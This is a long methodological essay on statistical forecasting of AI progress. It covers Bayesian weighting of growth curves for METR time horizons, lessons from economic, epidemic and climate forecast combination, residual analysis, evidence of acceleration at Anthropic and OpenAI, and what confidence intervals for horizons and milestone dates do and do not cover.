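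Measured horizons won't lie exactly on any curve. Suppose that they scatter around the correct one in a bell shape with a standard deviation of one doubling, which means that a measurement is often too high or too low by a factor of two. The probability that a curve gives to an observation is then proportional to:

exp(−(observed − predicted)² / 2)

If METR observes 2.9 doublings after 12 months, exactly what the superexponential curve predicts, the weights move from 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 to 0.45, 0.46 and 0.09. A whole year of data has moved one percentage point. Now suppose that METR observes 6.5 doublings after 24 months:

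| Curve | Old weight | Predicted doublings | Relative probability of 6.5 | Old weight × probability | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.45 | 5.3 | 0.51 | 0.228 | 0.39 |
| Superexponential | 0.45 | 7.2 | 0.76 | 0.344 | 0.59 |
| Subexponential | 0.10 | 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.02 |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.585. The chance of a ten-year horizon before the end of 2028 rises from 45% to 59%, but the exponential curve still has plenty of weight.

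Actual measurements from the first year were about as uninformative as the example suggests. The 50% horizon rose from 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or 2.7 doublings in ten months. METR changed its task set in between, so the comparison is rough. Starting from o3, the three curves predict 2.2, 2.4 and 2.1 doublings, all too low. The revised weights are 0.44, 0.47 and 0.09.

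The assumed error affects the weights as much as the data do. The hypothetical 6.5 would give the superexponential curve a weight of 0.84 if the standard deviation were half a doubling, but only 0.49 if it were two doublings. A forecaster should choose the standard deviation before seeing the result and make it large enough to cover more than measurement noise, since record-setting models arrive irregularly and some are far above the trend.

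The calculation also treats the first doubling time as known. But an exponential curve that doubles every 3.7 months, well within Lifland and Jurkovic's range, produces 6.5 doublings in 24 months. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a high 24-month total alone whether growth is accelerating or was faster than expected from the start, and has to compare the two years. The exponential curve gives the same number of doublings in each year, whatever its doubling time, while the superexponential curve gives 2.9 in the first and 4.3 in the second.

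Bayesian weights always sum to 1, so one model can get nearly all the weight even when every model in the ensemble predicted badly. If METR observed 11 doublings after 24 months, for example, the superexponential curve would get more than 99.9% of the weight, although 11 is almost four standard deviations above its prediction. Before revising the weights, a forecaster should check how probable the observation was under the whole ensemble and, if it was very improbable, look for a missing model.

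New data can widen a forecast. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether uncertainty about the coding milestone should shrink over the next year, the reply was that it should on average, but could grow if progress was slow, because more of the probability would then lie in the long tail of late dates. The three curves behave this way. With the old weights, the standard deviation of the date for a ten-year horizon is 38 months. Observing 6.5 doublings after 24 months cuts it to 25 months, but observing 4.5 raises it to 41.

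### Evidence that cannot move a weight

If two members give the same probability to an observation, that observation leaves their relative weights unchanged, however surprising it is. Lifland faced this difficulty when deciding how superexponential to make the AI Futures Model. Lifland's belief that the curve must eventually bend upwards hardly depended on past data, so fitting the bend to past data felt "a bit cheating". Lifland instead estimated how hard various jumps in horizon would be, without looking at what the estimates implied for the model, and then also gave some weight to fitting the past. This is defensible, but it means a few years of ordinary exponential growth would barely count against the belief.

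*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar objection to the November update. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI as more AI research. People with long timelines often think this step will be slow for other reasons, such as the difficulty of collecting data outside AI research. Both sides can expect AI to speed up research at Anthropic, so METR's report on that speed-up is not evidence for one view over the other. A forecaster who gave the slow step a 40% chance before the report should still give it about 40%, but move the date for a Superhuman AI Researcher earlier.

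Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably caused some of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the observation used in the AI Futures Model was partly wrong. Lifland and colleagues had kept the model's existing inputs and selected only the simulation runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. This is a Bayesian revision that treats each run as an ensemble member and gives zero weight to those that don't match. In the remaining runs, the median arrival date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the median moved later, because in most of the previously selected runs the speed-up had been rising faster than these two values imply.

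The remaining runs came from the edge of the distribution, where the model was least likely to be reliable. The group therefore sensibly ran simpler extrapolations alongside it and checked its inputs and structure for mistakes, whereas a strict Bayesian who trusted the model would have accepted February 2027.

### What economists, epidemiologists and climate scientists have found

Forecasters with many outcomes to learn from have often done no better than equal weights. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, used airline passenger numbers to show that a combination of two forecasts could have a smaller error than either one. They also derived the best weight for the first of two unbiased forecasts:

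w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

σ₁ and σ₂ are the two typical errors and ρ is their correlation. Suppose the errors are 1 and 1.2. If they are uncorrelated, the better forecast should get 0.59. At a correlation of 0.8 it should get 0.92, and at 0.9 it should get 1.29, with −0.29 for the other. So when members resemble each other, a small mistake about the correlation leads to a large mistake in the weights. A forecaster who estimates 0.9 from a short record, when the true correlation is 0.5, gets a combined variance of 1.33. Equal weights would have given 0.91.

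Economists call the success of the simple average the forecast combination puzzle. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) attributes it to the fact that the formula for the best weights treats them as fixed, while forecasters estimate them from noisy data. Estimating the weights adds variance and can bias the combination even if every member is unbiased, so "optimal" weights are not guaranteed to beat equal ones.

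This is a good argument against deriving precise weights from a few years of METR data, but a weaker one for equal weights in a timeline forecast. Economists usually average forecasts of the same quantity by people who are all reasonably competent, whereas an AI forecaster may list any number of curves, including some that hardly anyone believes. Equal weights on the three *AI 2027* shapes would raise the weight on subexponential growth from 10% to 33% simply because it is listed as a separate shape.

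The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub had far more data. It collected weekly forecasts from dozens of research teams and combined them into an ensemble, at first by averaging their quantiles and later by taking the median at each quantile. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 27 models over about a year. Only two thirds beat a naive baseline, and the models' accuracy varied widely between places and periods, while the ensemble was consistently accurate. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) tested whether weights based on past performance would improve the ensemble. It concluded that the equally weighted median was a good choice, because teams sometimes submitted badly wrong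 forecasts and the best team kept changing. Performance-based weights helped where some teams had forecast well for a long time.

People forecasting AI timelines can use the median too, but the Hub's evidence that it works doesn't apply to their forecasts. The Hub could score forecasts within weeks, in every state, and do so repeatedly. Even so, the errors at 20 weeks were three to five times as large as at one week. A timeline forecaster who sets weights by scoring curves a year ahead, then uses those weights five or ten years ahead, has much less evidence and is extrapolating much further.

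Climate science is the closest parallel, because nobody can yet check a projection for the end of the century. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, give each model a weight proportional to:

exp(−D_i² / σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−S_ij² / σ_S²))

D_i is the distance between model i and past observations, and S_ij is the distance between models i and j. The sum covers all the models other than i. A model loses weight if it fits the past badly or nearly duplicates another model, and the two σ values set how strict each penalty is. If three models are identical, a fourth is quite different and all four fit equally well, the identical models each get a sixth of the total weight and the fourth gets half.

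Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to a recent generation of climate models in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*. In a high-emissions scenario, weighting lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1 °C to 3.7 °C, because some of the models that projected the most warming fitted the past poorly. To test the weights, they treated each of a set of older models in turn as if it were the real world, set the weights from its simulated past, and compared the weighted forecast with its simulated future. Weighting improved the forecasts by about 17% on average.

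The penalty for resemblance applies directly to AI forecasts. If a forecaster combines three methods from the AI Futures Model with a model built separately, the three should together get little more weight than one method would. The reward for fitting the past is harder to apply to AI forecasts. Climate models are based on physical laws that will still hold in 2100, and scientists can compare them with decades of temperature, pressure and radiation data. The trend in AI time horizons covers about seven years, and the relation between horizon and research ability may change when AI starts doing the research.

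AI forecasters could still run the same test by treating each growth curve in turn as the truth. If growth follows the superexponential curve exactly, Lifland's starting weight of 0.45 on it rises to 0.46 after 12 months and 0.86 after 24. By then, the curve is only 13 months from reaching a ten-year horizon. The test covers only the curves on the forecasters' list.

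## What the residuals show

An AI model's residual is the logarithm of its measured time horizon minus the logarithm of the horizon on the fitted curve. The pattern of these residuals can show that a forecaster's list of curves is incomplete.

### Six models and a straight line

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 50% horizons for the six models below, all on its enlarged set of tasks. In an ordinary least-squares fit of the base-2 logarithms of these horizons against month of release, the horizon doubles every 4.5 months.

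| Model | Released | Measured horizon | Horizon on the line | Residual (doublings) | Times trend | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 3.5 min | 2.1 min | +0.76 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4, later version | Nov 2023 | 3.6 min | 7.2 min | −1.00 | 0.5 | −4.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 60 min | 74 min | −0.30 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 121 min | 101 min | +0.26 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
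| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 214 min | 188 min | +0.19 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 320 min | 300 min | +0.09 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

A residual of r doublings means an AI model's horizon is 2^r times the trend value. Multiplying r by the doubling time gives the number of months the AI model is ahead of the trend. For o3, r is 0.26, so its horizon of 121 minutes is 1.2 times the trend value, and the trend line reaches 121 minutes 1.2 months after o3's release.

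Residuals that change sign irregularly and stay about the same size are scatter, which any smooth curve would leave. The scatter here has a standard deviation of about two thirds of a doubling, so it is not unusual for a model to be a factor of 1.6 above or below the line.

A run of residuals with the same sign suggests that the curve has the wrong shape or that the pace has changed. Least-squares residuals from a straight line sum to zero, so they can't all be positive. If the data bend upwards, the residuals are positive at both ends and negative in the middle. The table has roughly this pattern, but a steady bend would make the last residuals grow, and these shrink. The first two models are also versions of the same model, so the low residual in November 2023 may only mean that OpenAI had not yet replaced GPT-4.

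When the residuals jump to a new level, it often means that developers have found a new method or trained a much larger model, but it can also come from a change in measurement. With METR's new tasks, the later GPT-4's estimated horizon fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. The horizons of the same six models double every 4.5 months on the new tasks, compared with 5.6 on the old ones. In March 2026 METR (2026) also corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which is larger than any of the last three residuals in the table.

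If residuals grow over time, the error variance isn't constant. METR has few long tasks, so the time horizons of recent models are harder to measure. Ordinary least squares gives every measurement the same weight regardless of precision, so a few noisy measurements of recent models can tilt the fitted line. A forecaster who assumes that recent measurements scatter as little as older ones will also publish too narrow a range.

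### Errors on later data

Residuals on the data used in a fit can't show how well a curve forecasts, because fitting works by making them small. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, is a fairer test of the line fitted to the six earlier models. That line predicts 8 hours, so Opus 4.6 was 1.5 times above trend and 2.6 months ahead. Refitting the line with Opus 4.6 included reduces the doubling time to 4.3 months and the model's residual from 0.59 doublings to 0.40. The residual shrinks because the line moves towards the new model, so the smaller value doesn't mean the original forecast was any better.

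A fifth-degree polynomial has six adjustable numbers, so it passes exactly through all six points and its residuals are all zero. But it predicts 46 hours for February 2026, an error of 1.9 doublings, which is more than three times the straight line's error.

CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares new models with METR's original forecast that time horizons would double every seven months. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and xAI's Grok 4 all reached their horizons one to three months early, so their horizons were 10% to 35% longer than forecast. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all four would be positive one time in 16. But three of the models came from one company, and rivals soon adopt each other's methods, so the four early results are weaker evidence of a faster pace than this calculation implies.

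### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested curves on later data many times over. It used four measures:

| Measure | What it is based on | First test starts from | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks | June 2024 | Strong evidence |
| METR's 50% horizon, as a logarithm | Software tasks | January 2024 | Strong evidence |
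| Combined mathematics index | Several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath | September 2024 | Strong evidence |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks | January 2025 | None |

The first of the eight candidate curves was a single straight line. The second was a pair of unconnected lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) and one for other models. The third was a line that could bend once if the data justified it. The other five were smooth curves that could speed up: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. METR's measure is the logarithm of the horizon, so under the exponential curve that logarithm itself grows exponentially.

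Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off date and measured its errors on later models. It then added one observation to the fit and repeated the test until the data ran out, a method called an expanding window. At each step it calculated the root mean square error, which gives heavy weight to large misses, for the next observation and for the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had already chosen the six-month error as the main test.

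On the three measures that showed acceleration, the pair of lines did best overall. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. But several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

To decide which curves were close to the best, Epoch AI removed each observation in turn and ranked the curves again. For daily data, it removed blocks of 10% instead. It counted a curve as "best-performing" if it beat the original top curve in at least 5% of these trials. This rule is generous for short series, because with 20 observations or fewer, a curve qualifies if removing just one observation puts it ahead of the original top curve. Epoch AI calls the method approximate and doesn't treat it as a formal statistical test.

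A single straight line fit WeirdML V2 best. On this benchmark, AI models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions on which developers have not concentrated their training. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change of pace might not have shown up. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models by trial and error. If progress has been slower elsewhere, extending the faster trends to all the work of an AI company will give too early a date.

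The expanding window kept later scores out of each fit, but Epoch AI chose the curves in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had arrived. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had little reason to propose a separate line for those models. Epoch AI also restricted the five smooth curves to steady or rising growth, so they could not show a slowdown. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up after 2023, but it did not test a plateau like the one Ge and colleagues predicted.

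The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October that year. The first date is several months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so either the dating is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

### Record-setting models and uneven gaps

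METR's trend line and the standard version of Epoch AI's data keep only the models that beat all earlier ones, which leaves out disappointing models and favours lucky measurements. Suppose several equally good models come out in the same quarter, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The highest of two scores will be 0.28 doublings too high on average, and the highest of five will be 0.58 too high. If companies go from two such releases a quarter to five, the record rises by about 23% even though the models are no better.

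Records also combine companies that speed up at different times. After METR reported on Anthropic's acceleration in November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated Epoch AI's index by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's pace had roughly doubled in 2024, when it held most of the records. Anthropic's pace did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025. A forecaster who looks only at the records sees two accelerations and might expect four times the original pace, although each company had sped up only once.

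A record can be missing because nobody measured it. METR warns that its list is incomplete, and in spring 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. When a model is missing from a series, the next one can look like a sudden jump.

Uneven gaps between releases also distort estimates of the pace of progress, because a pace calculated from two neighbouring releases mostly reflects the time between them. In Epoch AI's list of records, the index rose by 0.3 points in the two months between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, or under 2 points a year. It rose by 2 points in the 23 days between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, or 32 points a year. The average from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 was 13 points a year.

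Counting each release equally in the average error also gives busy months more influence. Epoch AI therefore ran versions with a value for every day, one carrying the last record forward until the next release and another drawing a straight line between records. When the last record is carried forward, the best model falls further behind a rising trend each day until its successor appears. With a three-month gap and a 4.5-month doubling time, it ends up two thirds of a doubling behind. A forecaster may therefore think progress is slow if they check the day before a release, and fast if they check the day after. Drawing a line between records avoids this, but the extra days add no new evidence, so a statistician who counts them as separate observations will be overconfident.

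Epoch AI reached the same main conclusions in every version it tried, including one that used the companies' main numbered releases whether or not they set records. The acceleration is therefore unlikely to come only from how the researchers selected or spaced the models.

### A new trend or a temporary lead

When a model is above the old trend line, its successors can fall back to the line, keep the same lead, or pull further ahead. Which of these happens affects the forecast for a distant milestone. Suppose the milestone is ten doublings above the line's present level and each doubling takes 4.5 months. The wait is 45 months if Opus 4.6's lead disappears and 42 months if it persists. If the lead marks a change to the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026, the wait is 34 months.

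One model's result isn't enough to tell which of these is happening. After a year, growth with a 3.6-month doubling time is only two thirds of a doubling ahead of growth with a 4.5-month one, which is the size of the ordinary scatter in the table. Other measures of the same model can help. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, noticed that Opus 4.6 was far above trend on the 50% horizon but close to a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on the 80% horizon. Some of its lead on the 50% horizon was therefore probably noise.

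The post argued that the fast growth since 2024 would not last. Companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and that spending would soon be too large to keep growing so quickly. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would leave horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. If the old pace then returned, models would stay about two years ahead of the old trend. The post predicted that the slowdown would begin in 2026 and be complete in 2027. The doubling time reported in November shows no slowdown.

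In the surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift minus 1 had doubled 3.6 times in seven months, or about once every two months. But the later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and which was well above the long-term trend in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To account for this lead, the AI Futures Project instead used the date when the trend would have reached Mythos Preview's score, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

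That correction implies that 12.5 months of normal progress took seven months, so Mythos Preview was about five and a half months ahead. With Kokotajlo's other estimates for the simple uplift model, the correction moves the forecast for Automated Coder from 8.5 months away to 15. The correction is right if Anthropic's progress then returned to its old pace. If the pace had really risen, the correction removes an acceleration that the forecast should include.

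Later evidence suggests that the pace had risen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's index scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Mythos Preview's lead had merely persisted, a line fitted to that year would show 1.5 to 1.7 times the old pace, depending on how the analyst joined it to the earlier trend. A jump alone is therefore possible, but those values are near the bottom of METR's interval. At 1.9 times the old pace, the corrected doubling time falls from 3.5 months to 1.8 months, close to the figure the AI Futures Project had started with.

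The size of the change depends heavily on the analysis. METR's alternative methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. One explanation METR offers for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, which also fit the data well. METR's description and dprkay's put Anthropic at about the same level today. If Anthropic's old pace was 15 points a year, METR's predicts a gain of about 29 points over the next year and dprkay's about 24, while a jump with no change of slope predicts 15.

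The cause of the change affects how long it will last. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that such help could compound, with better models speeding up the research that produces their successors. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's index scores rose at a roughly steady rate after its own change of pace, so if Nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's residuals from its old trend should keep growing by a similar amount each year. If Cotra is right, that amount should increase each year.

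Outsiders can't yet choose between these explanations, partly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra's own argument also gives a reason the faster pace might not last. Improvements get harder to find, so AI has to provide more and more help just to keep progress at its new speed. If that help stopped growing, the slope would fall back even if AI had caused the acceleration.

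### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a longer series with an even sharper break. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which measures how badly they predict text they have not seen. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next piece a probability of about 40%, and a model at 0.76 would give it about 47%.

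In a METR note, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to the losses of 13 of these models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit, so that model did not make the second line steeper.

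Loss fell unevenly over the period the first line covers. It dropped by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which would take more than three and a half years at the line's average pace. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The factor of seven therefore compares the recent fall with a period when loss was mostly flat.

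gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the recent fall is largely OpenAI catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing power it had not been able to use. If the whole period is treated as one trend, loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to about 0.76 in 2026, or roughly 0.06 a year. That is nearly three times the pace before the break, and well under half the pace after it. This seems a better starting assumption than a permanent sevenfold acceleration, because it explains the stall as well as the fall.

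Part of the break may come from measurement. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for this, the change would hide some real progress and make the early line too flat. The change would not explain a fall among the 2026 models. Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small.

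A break in loss also does not imply an equal break in capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 15 points a year, that gap is about a year and a half of progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given loss rose 52% as fast as it did for the best such models overall. A forecaster who put the factor of seven directly into a capability model would therefore forecast a date that is much too early.

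The explanations for the fall in loss predict different results within a year. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the pace since February, a year at the average pace since 2022, and nearly three years at the pace before the break.

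## What a confidence interval covers and what it leaves out

Forecasters give ranges for today's time horizon, for its doubling time and for the date of a milestone. People call all of these confidence intervals, but a range for a doubling time covers far fewer kinds of error than a range for a date. Readers who confuse the two will think the date is better known than it is.

### Four kinds of range

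A measurement interval estimates a quantity that exists now. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes on its enlarged task set, with an upper bound 2.3 times as high, or about 12 hours. This is a confidence interval in the strict sense. If METR repeated the measurement many times with fresh tasks and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true horizon.

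A slope interval expresses uncertainty about the growth rate behind a set of measurements. The LessWrong reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, put the doubling time at about 4.3 months, with a 95% Bayesian credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. This means that, if growth is exponential, the analyst thinks there is a 95% chance that the doubling time lies in that range. The analyst warned that the interval was too narrow because the calculation treated the human time for each task as exactly known.

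A prediction interval gives a range for a future outcome. Kwa and colleagues extended METR's long-run trend to estimate when the horizon would reach one month, and gave an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. They added that the date could be as early as the start of 2027 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued. That is more than a year before the interval begins, so the interval covers only the dates that are likely if the long-run trend continues.

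A stated range is a forecaster's own belief. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave one for Superhuman Coder after looking at their two models. The 80% ranges from Jurkovic's models ended in 2033 and 2044. Jurkovic's own range ran from 2026 to 2040, and its upper end did not come from a formula.

The straight line through METR's six models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much these ranges can differ. The usual regression formulas give these 95% intervals:

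| Quantity | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 6.3 months |
| Height of the trend line in February 2026 | 3.3 hours | 19 hours |
| Horizon of one new model in February 2026 | 1.7 hours | 38 hours |

With enough data, METR could make the top two intervals as narrow as it liked. The bottom one would stay wide because individual models scatter around the line by about two thirds of a doubling. Even if METR knew the line exactly, a new model could easily fall above or below it by a factor of 2.5.

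### How METR calculates its intervals

METR uses a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary between samples by repeatedly resampling the one sample available. Its roughly 230 tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. For each AI model, METR does the following:

1. It draws families at random until it has as many as it started with. It can draw the same family more than once, so some appear twice and others not at all.
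2. Within each family, it draws tasks in the same way.
3. For each task, it draws from the model's attempts, of which there are usually eight.
4. It fits the logistic curve to the resampled results and records the horizon.

After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval.

METR draws whole families because similar tasks tend to be easy or hard together, which makes a family of 20 tasks weaker evidence than 20 unrelated tasks. Repeated attempts at the same task add even less. If attempts at tasks of a given length were independent, an AI model would pass all its attempts or fail them all on about 60% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened on 83% of tasks. A model that fails a task once will usually fail it again, so METR learns much less from eight attempts at one task than from one attempt at each of eight tasks.

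The choice of tasks often changes a model's measured horizon by a factor of two in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, with a measured horizon of 12 hours, that would mean a range from 6 to 24 hours. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to about 7 hours, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

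Adding tasks narrows the interval. On the old task set, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, or 4.4 times the estimate. With the new long tasks, it was 2.3 times the estimate. But the bootstrap treats METR's estimated task lengths as exact, so the interval narrowed even though METR had timed people on few of the long tasks.

METR calculates the interval for each AI model separately, although all the models are tested on the same tasks. An unusually easy selection of tasks would raise several models' estimated horizons at once. These shared errors partly cancel when someone compares two models, so overlapping intervals don't mean the models are equally capable.

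The shared tasks also complicate METR's comparison of its old and new task sets. The new doubling time fell inside the interval for the old one, but METR pointed out that this interval describes how much the doubling time could vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Because the two sets share many tasks, their doubling times should differ by less than the interval allows, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

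Resampling also can't add tasks that METR never wrote, such as ones longer than 30 hours. METR designed its tasks instead of drawing them at random from the work of software engineers. The interval shows how the result might vary with other tasks of the same kind, but it is little help in predicting how an AI model would do on a month-long project inside an AI company.

### Curve choices and task lengths

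In March 2026 METR tested how much its horizons depend on choices that the bootstrap leaves unchanged, starting with the logistic curve. This curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures makes the curve shallower everywhere, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled.

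METR tried several other curves and fitting methods, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The results generally stayed inside the intervals, but most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon. That suggests the published 50% horizons for recent models are more likely to be too high than too low, which a reader can't tell from the interval.

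Replacing METR's curve with Nguyen and Fithian's, which is nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, moved the horizons of some older models outside METR's 95% intervals. These models had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the range where METR's curve fits worst.

The intervals do not account for errors in task lengths. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest listed times are probably shorter than listed, because overestimated tasks often end up at the top of such a list. An AI model that passes them then gets too much credit.

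METR estimated the effect of noise in the task lengths by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's estimated horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR has little confidence in this figure and could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

ErnestScribbler separated random errors in the human times from systematic ones. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals for horizons by only 14%, presumably because random errors largely cancel across many tasks. But if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or unusually slow, the errors would not cancel, and the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 4.5 months, an error of that size would move a forecast date by about five months.

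ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, since people who gave up would probably have needed longer than those who finished. METR's noise correction lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6, so applying only one of the two corrections could make a forecaster's estimate less accurate. Until someone applies both corrections together, widening the interval is safer than moving the estimate.

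### How errors grow with distance

An error in today's horizon usually moves the forecast date by months, but the error from extending a trend grows the further ahead one forecasts. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast it grows and tested the result on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer.

They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

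y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Each year y changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n_t with a standard deviation of K. The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it k years ahead. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways. The k future shocks add up to a variance of kK². The estimate of μ has a variance of K²/m, and because the forecaster multiplies it by k, it contributes k²K²/m. The total is:

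error variance = K² × (k + k²/m)

Suppose the AI time horizon doubles every 4.5 months on average, or 2.67 times a year. A forecaster has six yearly changes to learn from, and a typical shock is one doubling, a value chosen for illustration.

| Years ahead | Variance from future shocks | Variance from the estimated trend | Typical error, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
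| 6 | 6 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 24 | 6.0 |

Future shocks matter most over the first few years. Not knowing the true trend matters just as much at six years, the length of the data, and more after that.

A milestone eight doublings away has an expected wait of three years. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same six changes, so the errors follow a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than a normal distribution. The chance that the horizon has passed the milestone reaches 10% after 2.1 years and 90% after 4.6 years, so the 80% range runs from 11 months early to 19 months late. The range is lopsided because errors have more time to build up before a late arrival than before an early one.

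A random walk treats any lead over the trend as permanent, while a straight-line fit like METR's treats it as temporary, so it gives narrower intervals for the same data. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

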